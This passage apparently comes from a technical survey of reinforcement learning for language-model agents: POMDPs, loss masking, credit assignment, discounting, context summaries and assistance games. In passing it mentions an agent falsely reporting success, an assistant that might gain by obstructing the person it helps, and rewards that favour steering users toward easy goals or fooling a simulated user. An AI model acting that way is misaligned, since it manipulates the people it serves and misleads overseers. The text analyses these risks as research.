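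The contrast comes partly from how the survey defines the state. For preference fine-tuning, the state is the prompt, which the model sees in full, and it doesn't include the user's intention. For agents, the state is the whole world, including files the model hasn't opened. If the state were the world in both cases, the model would see only part of it in both. Tools would still make a difference, because they let the model uncover some of the hidden part before answering, for example by opening a file.

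The survey also says that text leaves the outside world unchanged, while a tool call either fetches information or changes something. Separating the two kinds of tool call is useful because a search changes the information available to the model, while an edit changes the file itself. But the claim about text fits private reasoning better than messages to a user. In the workshop session, the assistant's draft led the user to correct it and move the start time. *U-Fold* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead counts both tool calls and responses to the user as actions, and its state consists of a database and the user. A response can then change the user's part of the state, just as a tool call can change the database.

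Published systems often have only some of the features in the agent column. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls its problem a POMDP, but it writes the transitions as deterministic, lets the policy read the state, gives one reward at the end and uses no discount. Its code adds each result from the environment to the transcript, which the model reads before it acts.

### What the latest observation leaves out

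Zhang, Geng and colleagues write that an agent chooses its action from the current observation. An agent that did this literally would discard most of what it had learned. In the thermostat example, one "cold" reading from the hallway raises the belief that the bedroom is cold from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. A controller that uses only the latest reading stays at 73% no matter how many "cold" readings it gets. If the readings are "cold" and then "warm", the correct belief is 43%, but the latest reading alone gives 22%.

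The loss is often larger with tools, because each result tends to contain a different fact. In the workshop session, the user gives the new room number in a message, and the assistant then opens the schedule. The schedule is now the latest observation and doesn't contain the new number, so an assistant that reads only this observation can see where to write but doesn't have the number to enter.

Working systems avoid the problem by keeping earlier results in the context. If the survey's "observation" means the whole transcript, no earlier results are lost, but the transcript can then serve as the state of an MDP, which makes the POMDP label less informative.

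### Text that the model did not write

An agent's transcript mixes the model's tokens with environment tokens, and the training algorithm has to treat them differently. Changing the network's weights doesn't change what a search engine returns, so the environment's probabilities drop out, as the user's did in the KL penalty for conversations. Only the model's own tokens contribute to the gradient:

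$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_{i \in M} \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid y_{<i}) \Big].$$

Here $G$ is the undiscounted return, $y_{<i}$ is all the text before token $i$, and $M$ is the set of positions whose tokens the model wrote. Developers implement the restriction to $M$ with a loss mask, which has a 1 for every token the model wrote and a 0 for every other token.

Suppose the model writes a 20-token query, receives 450 tokens of search results and writes a 30-token answer. Without a mask, 450 of the 500 terms in the sum are for tokens in the search results. If the answer is right, training makes the model more likely to write those results itself, and so to invent search results. If the answer is wrong, training makes it less likely to write text that may have been accurate.

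*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to query databases, applies the mask to the loss and to the ratio of new to old probabilities that PPO-style algorithms clip. The query results stay in the context so that later steps can use them. A mask that is off by a few tokens causes no visible error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore recommends building the mask piece by piece as the transcript grows, and checking that it is as long as the transcript and contains at least one 1.

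*Tool-Star* (2025) tested training without the mask on a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools. The reward quickly fell to −1 and stayed there. The paper contrasts this with earlier single-tool experiments and suggests that output from several tools makes training less stable. This is one ablation on one small model, but the gradient formula gives an independent reason to expect problems without the mask.

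The mask doesn't remove the luck error in the closed-form optimum, which comes from treating the environment's replies as something the model can choose.

The gradient formula covers reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates recorded transcripts, masking the environment's tokens is only a convention. A model trained to predict those tokens learns the transition probabilities, which might help it choose actions. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, in which about 45% of the tokens were terminal output. One group of models learned to predict only the actions, and another learned to predict the output as well. Both groups then went through the same GRPO training, with no loss on the terminal output.

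The table gives success rates after GRPO, in per cent, on 89 terminal tasks and on 225 code-editing tasks unlike those in training. "Any of 16" is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

| Model and test | Learned actions only | Learned actions and output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, terminal, one attempt | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, terminal, any of 16 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, terminal, one attempt | 12.3 | 11.0 |
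| Qwen3-8B, terminal, any of 16 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, code editing, one attempt | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, code editing, one attempt | 12.7 | 14.2 |

The clearest gain is in code editing with the smaller model. Several other gaps are not much larger than the standard errors of 0.4 to 1.4 points. Those errors come from resampling the attempts, so they don't include differences between training runs. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues also found that training on actions alone left the models worse at predicting terminal output than before any fine-tuning. They attribute the benefit to keeping this ability, because models that kept it tried a wider range of commands during GRPO.

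### One reward for many calls

An agent may make dozens of tool calls before it learns whether it succeeded. GRPO, applied directly to such a run, gives every token in every call the same advantage. If an agent finds the right file, edits the wrong row and then reports success, a failed check at the end penalizes all three steps equally.

*VETTA*, a system from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), trains a critic to make two kinds of estimate: the value of the situation before each response, and the value before each token within it. The estimates yield a turn advantage $A_k$ for response $k$ and a token advantage $A_{k,j}$ for its $j$-th token. The system combines them as

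$$A_k + \alpha\,\big(A_{k,j} - \bar{A}_k\big),$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the average token advantage in that response and $\alpha$ sets how much the differences between tokens count. For example, take a response with a turn advantage of 0.3 and three tokens with advantages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so with $\alpha = 1$ the tokens receive 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. These still average 0.3, so the turn estimate alone decides how much credit the whole response gets.

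In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a mixture of the two kinds of credit beat either kind alone on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on a simulated shopping site (WebShop). With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full system reached success rates of 95.5% on ALFWorld and 76.0% on WebShop, ahead of every baseline. The standard deviations come from three rounds of sampling from each trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary across training runs.

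### Discounting by token and by call

The survey's objective multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, but what counts as a step is unclear. Each text token is an action, but so is a whole tool call, even if it takes many tokens to write. Counting a tool call as one step gives a different objective from counting each of its tokens as a step, unless $\gamma = 1$, in which case the return is the same either way.

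If an agent makes ten calls of 200 tokens each and then receives a reward of 1, a discount of 0.99 per token makes the reward worth about two billionths at the first token, while a discount of 0.95 per call makes it worth 0.63 at the first call. A discount of 0.99974 per token would match 0.95 per call, but only for calls of exactly 200 tokens.

The choice can also change which plan is best. Suppose an agent can either reason at length and make one tool call, or make three quick calls, and each plan succeeds 90% of the time.

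| Plan | Tokens written | Calls | Value at 0.999 per token | Value at 0.95 per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, then one call | 400 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Three quick calls | 150 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

A discount applied at each token penalises long reasoning, while one applied at each tool call penalises only the number of calls. Developers might want either effect, because long reasoning uses computing time and extra calls may cost money or disturb a live system. But they should choose deliberately, since a per-token discount would teach the agent here to act without reasoning first.

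Environment tokens can make the distortion worse. If the first two quick calls each returned 1,000 tokens of results, and the algorithm counted those tokens as steps, the value of the second plan would fall from 0.78 to 0.10. *VETTA* skips environment tokens and uses a discount of 0.95 per turn and 1 per token. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) keeps a single chain of tokens but applies one discount within a turn and another between turns; setting these to 1 and 0.95 would reproduce the last column of the table. *VAGEN* (2025) estimates the advantage of each turn, adds it at the turn's last token and passes it back through the earlier tokens with a separate token discount. *Turn-PPO* (2025) gives the whole response one advantage instead of crediting tokens separately, and takes as much computation as the token-level version.

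### Training with a growing horizon

The horizon is also a training choice. Xi and colleagues trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models in five environments, without first fine-tuning them on demonstrations. On search questions, training with a limit of five turns was stable but levelled off early. Progress was faster with a limit of ten, but performance then collapsed. They therefore start with a low limit and raise it in stages, a method they call ScalingInter-RL.

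These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Environment | Before training | Fixed turn limit | Growing turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search questions | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| Science simulator (SciWorld) | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for about 30 points of the average gain, and the growing limit adds about 4. Those 4 points are less certain. WebArena scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 test tasks, so the four-point gain there would be two more tasks solved. Gains were largest in simulated worlds with fixed rules. On SciWorld, the untrained model often issued invalid commands, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning which commands the simulator accepts.

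### Scoring single steps without a reward model

A process reward model could identify which tool calls helped, but it is hard to build for agents. Annotators would have to judge every step of long runs, or a program would have to restart runs from the middle many times. Restarting fails when a step can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing step scores from two existing models, the trained policy and its reference policy.

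They write the agent's problem as an MDP whose state is all the text so far. Transitions are certain within a step and random when the model finishes it, because a user's message or a tool result then arrives. Under the KL-penalised objective, the reward for a token is

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

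When transitions are deterministic, the value terms cancel along the run, and the log ratios of the two policies sum to the reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, as with the token rewards in RTO. A random tool result prevents this cancellation, so the two policies alone don't determine the reward.

They do still determine the advantage of each action:

$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

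This rearranges the formula for the best policy in a conversation. Oh and colleagues call the quantity the progress advantage. In the haggling example with $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy opens high 73% of the time and the reference policy 50%, so the high opening scores 0.1 × log(0.73/0.50), or about +0.04. The fair opening scores about −0.06. Neither score depends on whether the customer buys, because $Q^*$ averages over the customer's replies. The progress advantage therefore measures the quality of a decision, regardless of luck.

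In the main experiment, each model attempted every task eight times, and a scoring method picked one attempt. The table shows the average success rate (%) across four tool-use benchmarks.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| Best trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Progress advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

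The progress advantage closes more than 40% of the gap between a random and a perfect choice, while the trained reward models close almost none. Most of the gain comes from online shopping and airline customer service. On the AgentDojo benchmark, a single attempt that always took the most likely token did better than the selected attempt for both models (48.5% against 43.3%, and 94.8% against 91.8%).

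A second test used the progress advantage to predict whether a run had succeeded. AUROC is the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across four models, the progress advantage reached 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks. Oh and colleagues say in their introduction that it beats a strong commercial model acting as judge, which is true for three of the four models on airline tasks. On retail tasks the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was far ahead, scoring 0.85 to 0.90 for three of the four.

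The theory assumes that the trained policy is optimal and that the reference is the one used in training. Outsiders can't check either assumption for public models, so the experiments used base or intermediate checkpoints as stand-ins for the reference. In a controlled test, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on two puzzle games and picked one of 128 attempts per puzzle. In Sokoban, where moves always work, scoring with the true reference found a successful attempt every time, but scoring with the base model beat a random pick by only 4.1 points. In FrozenLake, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, every reference gave a similar improvement and fell well short of a perfect choice. The haggling example would predict this, because the score doesn't separate lucky attempts from unlucky ones.

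Oh and colleagues also extend the result to algorithms that clip updates instead of penalising divergence. Their proof shows that a policy held close to its reference by clipping has a small KL divergence from it. It doesn't show that the policy has the exponential form that the advantage formula needs, so the evidence for the extension is mostly experimental.

### When the history no longer fits

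The agent has so far been able to read everything that has happened, but a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and tool results fill it quickly. *AgentBrew* (2026) reports that real tool-use runs often exceed 100,000 tokens, because one call may return a full web page or a long query result. In *ReSum* (2025), failed searches frequently exceeded a 32,000-token limit, and the system had to cut them.

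Once text drops out of the window, a fact the agent has already read becomes part of the hidden state. *MaxIM* (2026) says that a bounded context makes the problem "fundamentally partially observable". This differs from a textbook POMDP, where the problem itself fixes what the decision-maker observes. Here the agent partly decides, because it usually replaces old text with a summary of its own. *MaxIM* treats the summary as the output of a policy,

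$$z_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where the new summary $z_t$ depends on the previous summary, the last action and the latest observation. The summary does the job of a belief, but it is a short text rather than a probability for every hidden state, and nothing guarantees that it keeps what later steps will need.

Language models can perform better with less context, because irrelevant text worsens their decisions. In theory, an optimal decision-maker never gains by discarding information. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) tested an agent that fills in expense reports. The agent completed 71.0% of the tasks with the full history, 79.0% with only the last five tool calls, and 91.6% with those calls plus a summary of earlier progress. The full history contained old copies of forms that no longer matched the screen.

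Summaries can also remove details that matter. Su and colleagues studied this problem in simulated customer service and life-service tasks, where the user's requests shift during the conversation. They call replacing old text with a compressed version "context folding", and it usually discards the original. *U-Fold* instead keeps the full record outside the context. At each new user message, one model call writes a summary and a to-do list, and another selects the past tool results needed for the list. The agent acts on these two texts and on whatever has happened since that message.

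The table shows U-Fold's average gain in points, across nine groups of tasks, over an agent that reads the full history and over two earlier folding methods, ReSum and IterResearch.

| Model | Over full history | Over *ReSum* | Over IterResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-30B | 1.5 | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.4 | 15.8 | 27.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |
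| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 7.3 | 9.5 |

The small gains over the full history imply that both older folding methods did worse than no folding on these tasks. With GPT-4.1, for instance, *ReSum* trailed the full history by about 10 points. Agents using the older methods also repeated many tool calls to recover facts left out of their summaries, which in POMDP terms means repeating actions to regain earlier observations.

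*U-Fold* helped more when Su and colleagues padded the tool results with irrelevant text. On two groups of tasks, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 27.0 and 12.0 with folding, against 11.0 and 4.0 with the full history. Summary quality also matters, since the 4-billion-parameter agent's score on delivery tasks rose from 10.0 to 17.0 when GPT-4.1 wrote its summaries. Su and colleagues also report a 71.4% "win rate" over the full history on long tasks, but they define it as the number of tasks *U-Fold* solved divided by the number the full-history agent solved, so 71.4% would mean that *U-Fold* solved fewer tasks.

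### Training an agent on its own summaries

Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, build the summary into the training problem. They start from a POMDP with a hidden environment state. Their method, STEP-HRL, uses one network in three roles:

- The high-level policy picks the next subtask, such as "find a mug". It reads the instruction, the list of finished subtasks, the last summary and the current observation.
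- The low-level policy picks an action, reading only the subtask, the current summary and the current observation.
- The progress policy rewrites the summary after each action. It reads the subtask, the old summary, the action and the new observation.

No role reads the full history, so the input stays about the same size throughout a run. The policy first learns to imitate expert runs, which the DeepSeek model had divided into subtasks and annotated with summaries. It then trains with offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded runs instead of new ones. A critic estimates the value of each recorded action, and the policy learns to favour actions that did better than expected.

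GLIDER, an earlier hierarchical method, also divides tasks into subtasks but reads the accumulated history. These are the scores on tasks that the models hadn't seen in training:

| Model | ScienceWorld, GLIDER | ScienceWorld, STEP-HRL | ALFWorld, GLIDER | ALFWorld, STEP-HRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 65.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 58.5 | 74.1 | 70.9 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 97.8 |

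The gains are large and appear with all three models, but reinforcement learning explains only part of them. Zhen and colleagues report that imitation alone beat the earlier methods, which suggests that the annotated summaries are a major cause. They acknowledge that such annotations are hard to produce for tasks without clear subtasks.

Their ablation also tests the survey's rule of acting on the current observation. Without the progress policy, the agent chose each action from only the subtask and the latest observation, and its scores on unseen ScienceWorld tasks fell with every model. Zhen and colleagues explain that many situations then looked the same to the agent but called for different actions.

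## How is a user's unstated goal modelled?

When a user doesn't say whether they mean the March or the April workshop, the multi-turn MDP treats the difference between these goals as chance variation in the user's replies. A POMDP makes the user's goal a hidden part of the state.

### A conversation with a hidden goal

The version in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has these parts:

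- The state $(h_k, g)$ combines the conversation so far, $h_k$, with the user's latent goal $g$. The assistant sees only $h_k$.
- The action $y_k$ is a whole message from the assistant.
- The observation is the user's next message, drawn from $P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g)$. The goal stays the same throughout.
- One reward between 0 and 1 arrives when the conversation ends, and the discount factor is 1.

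The reward formula includes only the conversation, but in the paper's experiments the reward also depends on the goal. In maths tutoring, for example, a judge compares the assistant's answer with the solution to a problem that only the simulated student has seen in full.

Since the conversation is visible, the belief only has to cover goals, and the updating rule from the thermostat example becomes

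$$b'(g) \propto P_U(x_{k+1} \mid h_k, y_k, g)\, b(g).$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to mean the March or the April workshop. If users leave out the month 75% of the time when they mean April, the larger workshop, and 50% of the time when they mean March, then a request that names no month raises the belief that the user means April from 50% to 0.375/(0.375 + 0.25), or 60%.

Designers of telephone and voice systems used POMDPs long before large language models. *POMDP-Based Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems* (Young, Gašić, Thomson and Williams, 2013) reviews this work. Speech recognisers often misheard callers, so the systems kept a belief about both what the user had said and what the user wanted. The goals were usually combinations of a few fields, such as a restaurant's area, price and cuisine. A general assistant receives typed text, which avoids most of these recognition errors,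 but nobody can list everything its users might want.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the belief is 0.6 that the user means the April schedule and 0.4 that they mean March. Updating the right schedule earns a reward of 1, updating the wrong one earns 0, and asking a clarifying question subtracts 0.1 for the user's time and patience. Updating the April schedule immediately has an expected reward of 0.6. If the reply to a question would settle which schedule the user means, asking first has an expected reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because it adds 0.4 by avoiding the wrong guess in 40% of conversations.

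Asking is worth 0.9 whatever the assistant believes, while answering is worth the probability of the likelier goal. So the assistant should ask whenever it gives the likelier goal a probability below 0.9. If replies are sometimes unclear and point to the right workshop only 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 at the same starting belief, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

| Belief in the likelier goal | Answer now | Ask, with a clear reply | Ask, with an 80% reliable reply |
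|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Suppose a rater who knows the goal compares single replies, preferring a correct update to a question and a question to a wrong update. The rater prefers the guess in 60% of comparisons, although asking has a 50% higher value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate gives the guess a reward 0.41 higher than the question. With $\beta = 0.1$, the closed-form optimum multiplies the odds of guessing by about 58, which turns a reference policy that guesses 50% of the time into one that guesses 98% of the time. With two possible goals, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so this rater never prefers the question more than half the time. With many possible goals, the likeliest one can have a probability below 0.5, and then the rater also favours asking.

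To a contractor who also assumes April, the guess looks correct nearly every time.

Comparing finished conversations doesn't always fix this. An immediate correct update is slightly better than the same update after a question, so a judge who never errs prefers the guess in 60% of comparisons, even though the guess wins by only 0.1 and loses by 0.9. A judge who instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with values of 1, 0.9 and 0 for the three outcomes, often misses small differences, and the question wins 57% of the time. Scoring each finished conversation avoids the problem, since the average score is the expected value in the table.

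### The user as a second player

The dialogue POMDP treats the user as part of the environment, with fixed habits of speech, but real users adapt. Someone who has seen the assistant pick the wrong workshop may name the month next time. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this adaptation by making the user a second player in a game with the assistant. Later work calls such models assistance games.

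A human and a robot act in the same world, whose state $s$ changes according to $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions. Both receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but only the human observes $\theta$, the parameters that determine what is rewarded. Both know the prior distribution over $\theta$ and see the state and each other's actions. The reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because the robot's later actions earn more reward for both if it has a better idea of $\theta$.

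In one example, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. If $\theta$ is 0.48, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.04. A robot that treats this as expert behaviour would infer that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The best demonstration for a learner is therefore not the most efficient way to do the task. This undercuts methods that infer a person's reward by assuming that the person acts optimally, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect users to depart from that assumption.

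A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) is a game in which several players share a reward but see different things. Dec-POMDPs are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about what the others have seen. Assistance games are easier because the human's only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that solving an ordinary POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, one for each pair of world state and goal, gives the best pair of policies. The robot then needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$ to choose its actions. The result assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which a user and a newly installed assistant can't do.

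If the human's policy is fixed instead, the robot again faces an ordinary POMDP, as Shah, Freire and colleagues showed in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). The paper also describes learning from feedback as a special case of assistance with two restrictions. The robot does all its learning in an opening phase and then acts without learning more, and the human's actions during that phase only convey information and don't change the world.

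Training from human comparisons fits this description. The contractors' comparisons are the opening phase, the Bradley–Terry model is the assumption about how the human behaves, and deployment is the phase in which the model acts. Once no more evidence can arrive, the best the robot can do is maximise the average reward under its belief, so maximising a learned reward is reasonable within these restrictions. However, the restrictions rule out learning from the user. In the workshop example, comparisons could teach the model that 60% of such requests mean April, and it would then earn 0.6. It could earn 0.9 only by treating this user's reply as evidence about the goal.

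Standard practice also differs from the special case in two ways. The contractors who reveal their preferences are usually not the people the model later assists, and developers fit one reward model instead of keeping a belief over many.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a different restriction, under which the assistant will learn the true reward later but can learn nothing about it until then. The best policy balances expected reward against the ability to do well under a range of possible rewards. An assistant that can't reach the user could therefore edit a copy of the schedule, so that either workshop's row can still be restored.

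### Assistance games at scale

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than $10^{400}$. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose 1 for each mistake. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to infer the plan from what the person builds and corrects.

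Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant with PPO, but the assistant hardly helped. A block that is right with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so placing a block loses points on average when the assistant is less than 50% sure it is right. An untrained assistant is rarely more than 50% sure, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

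The paper's algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. A neural network reads the history and predicts the block at each position in the finished house, the human's next action, and the value of the situation. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to look ahead. The same human model completed 70.8% of the house alone, 74.1% with the best PPO assistant, and 79.8% with this algorithm.

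The choice of human model also mattered. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people. Models that choose the best actions for a known goal predicted these people's actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Models that imitated the recordings predicted the actions well but completed only about 40% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. A model that combined imitation with search predicted well and built at a realistic speed (75% in ten minutes), so Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train the final assistant.

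They then compared the assistant with two alternatives meant to resemble current practice. One learned only to predict the human's next action, as code-completion tools do. The other was also fine-tuned to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Actions by the human model | Share built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
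| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

Real players agreed with the ranking, rating the imitating assistant 1.7, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and an expert human 4.0 for helpfulness on a five-point scale. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistance-game assistant than when they built alone.

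This is good evidence that a model trained on simulated people can help real ones, at least with this task. It is weaker evidence against preference training, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not run a full RLHF baseline. They explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and that a rater could hardly say whether moving left is better than moving up. The winning assistant also had more information, since it trained on exact rewards computed from the hidden plan, while the imitating assistant learned from a small set of recordings.

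For language models, they only sketch an approach. The messages would be the actions, and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would read the task description and judge whether the conversation achieved the task. For a coding assistant, the hidden goal could instead be a set of test cases. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to fool the simulated user, because the judge doesn't rely on the user's impression.

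### Goals that cannot be listed in advance

The Minecraft goals are numerous, but each is a grid of blocks. Goals in conversation share no such form, and people often settle what they want along the way. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who first asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, then adds that it must contain no dairy. An ordinary assistance game would need every possible shopping basket listed before the conversation starts, and a single goal fixed throughout.

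The open-universe assistance game replaces the single goal $\theta$ with a set of goals $\{\theta_t^i\}$ that can grow, shrink or change at each step. Each goal is a sentence in ordinary language, and the transition function includes the probability of each next set of goals. The reward is the number of current goals that the state satisfies. The game can therefore represent shoppers who change their minds, but it also rewards an assistant for leading the user to adopt goals that are easy to satisfy.

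Nobody can compute an exact belief over all sets of sentences, so Ma and colleagues approximate it with a language model. After each round of dialogue, the model proposes new candidate sets, discards implausible ones and ranks the rest. In one version, it compares candidates in pairs and picks the more likely one given the conversation. Each win adds two points to a candidate's $\alpha$ and each loss adds two to its $\beta$, with smaller additions for ties. The candidate's score is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so one that wins two comparisons and loses one scores 4/6, or 0.67. The assistant then acts on candidates with high and reliable scores, or discusses the doubtful ones further.

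The scores rank goals, but they are not probabilities. If the assistant compares two candidates once, the likelier one scores 1 and the other 0, whether the true belief in the likelier one is 51% or 99%. In the worked example, the assistant should ask at 51% and answer at 99%. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal, but they report that it matched users' intentions better than assistants that only read the conversation, in shopping, household robotics and coding. Language models played the users and judged most of the results.

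### Training language models to resolve uncertainty

Several recent systems use most of the Minecraft group's method, though they are not described as assistance games. The model talks to a simulated user who has a hidden task, and it receives a score at the end. The common difficulty is again credit assignment, because a good question brings no immediate reward.

Wang and colleagues divide the final score among the turns. Their method, called ITPO, trains a second copy of the language model as a scorer. Each token gets a reward of the same form as in RTO, $\beta \log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\phi$ is the scorer's probability for the token. The scorer learns to make these rewards, summed over the conversation, predict the outcome. Single-token rewards fluctuated during training, so they add up the rewards within each message to get a turn score $\mathcal{R}^k$. The normalised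 version then gives turn $k$ a share of the outcome $R$:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}^k = \frac{e^{\mathcal{R}^k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\mathcal{R}^j/\eta}}\; R.$$

Suppose a conversation consists of a question and a correct update, and ends with an outcome of 0.9. If the scorer scores the question 1 and the update 0, with $\eta = 1$, the question gets 73% of the outcome (0.66) and the update gets the remaining 0.24.

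A 3-billion-parameter model was trained on three tasks, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the user. In the first, a student reveals a maths problem piece by piece. In the second, a user wants an article resembling a hidden target, and BLEU measures the overlap in wording. In the third, a patient describes symptoms. The table compares ways of dividing the outcome with GRPO training.

| Task and measure | Before training | Same reward for every turn | Random shares | Shares set by a judge model | Shares learned by ITPO |
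|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, accuracy (%) | 25.8 | 26.4 | 26.6 | 30.6 | 31.1 |
| Articles, BLEU | 25.0 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Medicine, diagnosis score | 25.5 | 66.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 71.7 |

Random shares did no better than a single reward, so the gain comes from identifying the turns that mattered. An ordinary language model acting as judge did nearly as well on two of the three tasks. The table has no error bars, and the half-point gaps between the last two columns are too small to interpret. Three human experts picked the best and worst turn in 32 conversations, and the normalised scorer agreed with 48 of their 64 choices.

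Because each turn's reward is a share of the outcome, a conversation that fails gives every turn zero, including a good question. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, reward the question separately. They measure how much the user's reply changed what the model did next:

$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \Big(\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big).$$

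Here $o_t$ is the reply, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the model's next message, and $\varnothing$ is the placeholder text "No information found". If the model opens the March schedule with probability 0.98 after reading "the March one", but with probability 0.4 without the reply, the reward for the question is log(0.98/0.4), or about 0.90. The reward is zero if the reply doesn't change the probability of the model's next message.

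Their training adds this reward to GRPO's usual advantage and gives it more weight when all attempts at a task had the same outcome, because GRPO alone learns nothing from such a group of attempts. Early in training, this happened in 31–42% of groups on two benchmarks and in 76–81% on a benchmark of long customer-service tasks.

Kong and colleagues call their problem a Dec-POMDP. But their formal model has only one policy, and the user appears only through the observations, so it is the POMDP described at the start of this section. They prove that a model needs a minimum amount of information to find the right goal among $M$ equally likely ones with an error rate of at most $\delta$:

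$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta \log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\delta$. With eight goals and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 1.56. A yes-or-no reply carries at most log 2, or 0.69, so the model needs at least three of them. The proof equates the reward with information by comparing the policy to its average over all replies the user might have given. The training compares it to its behaviour after the placeholder, which may be different, so the guarantee applies only approximately.

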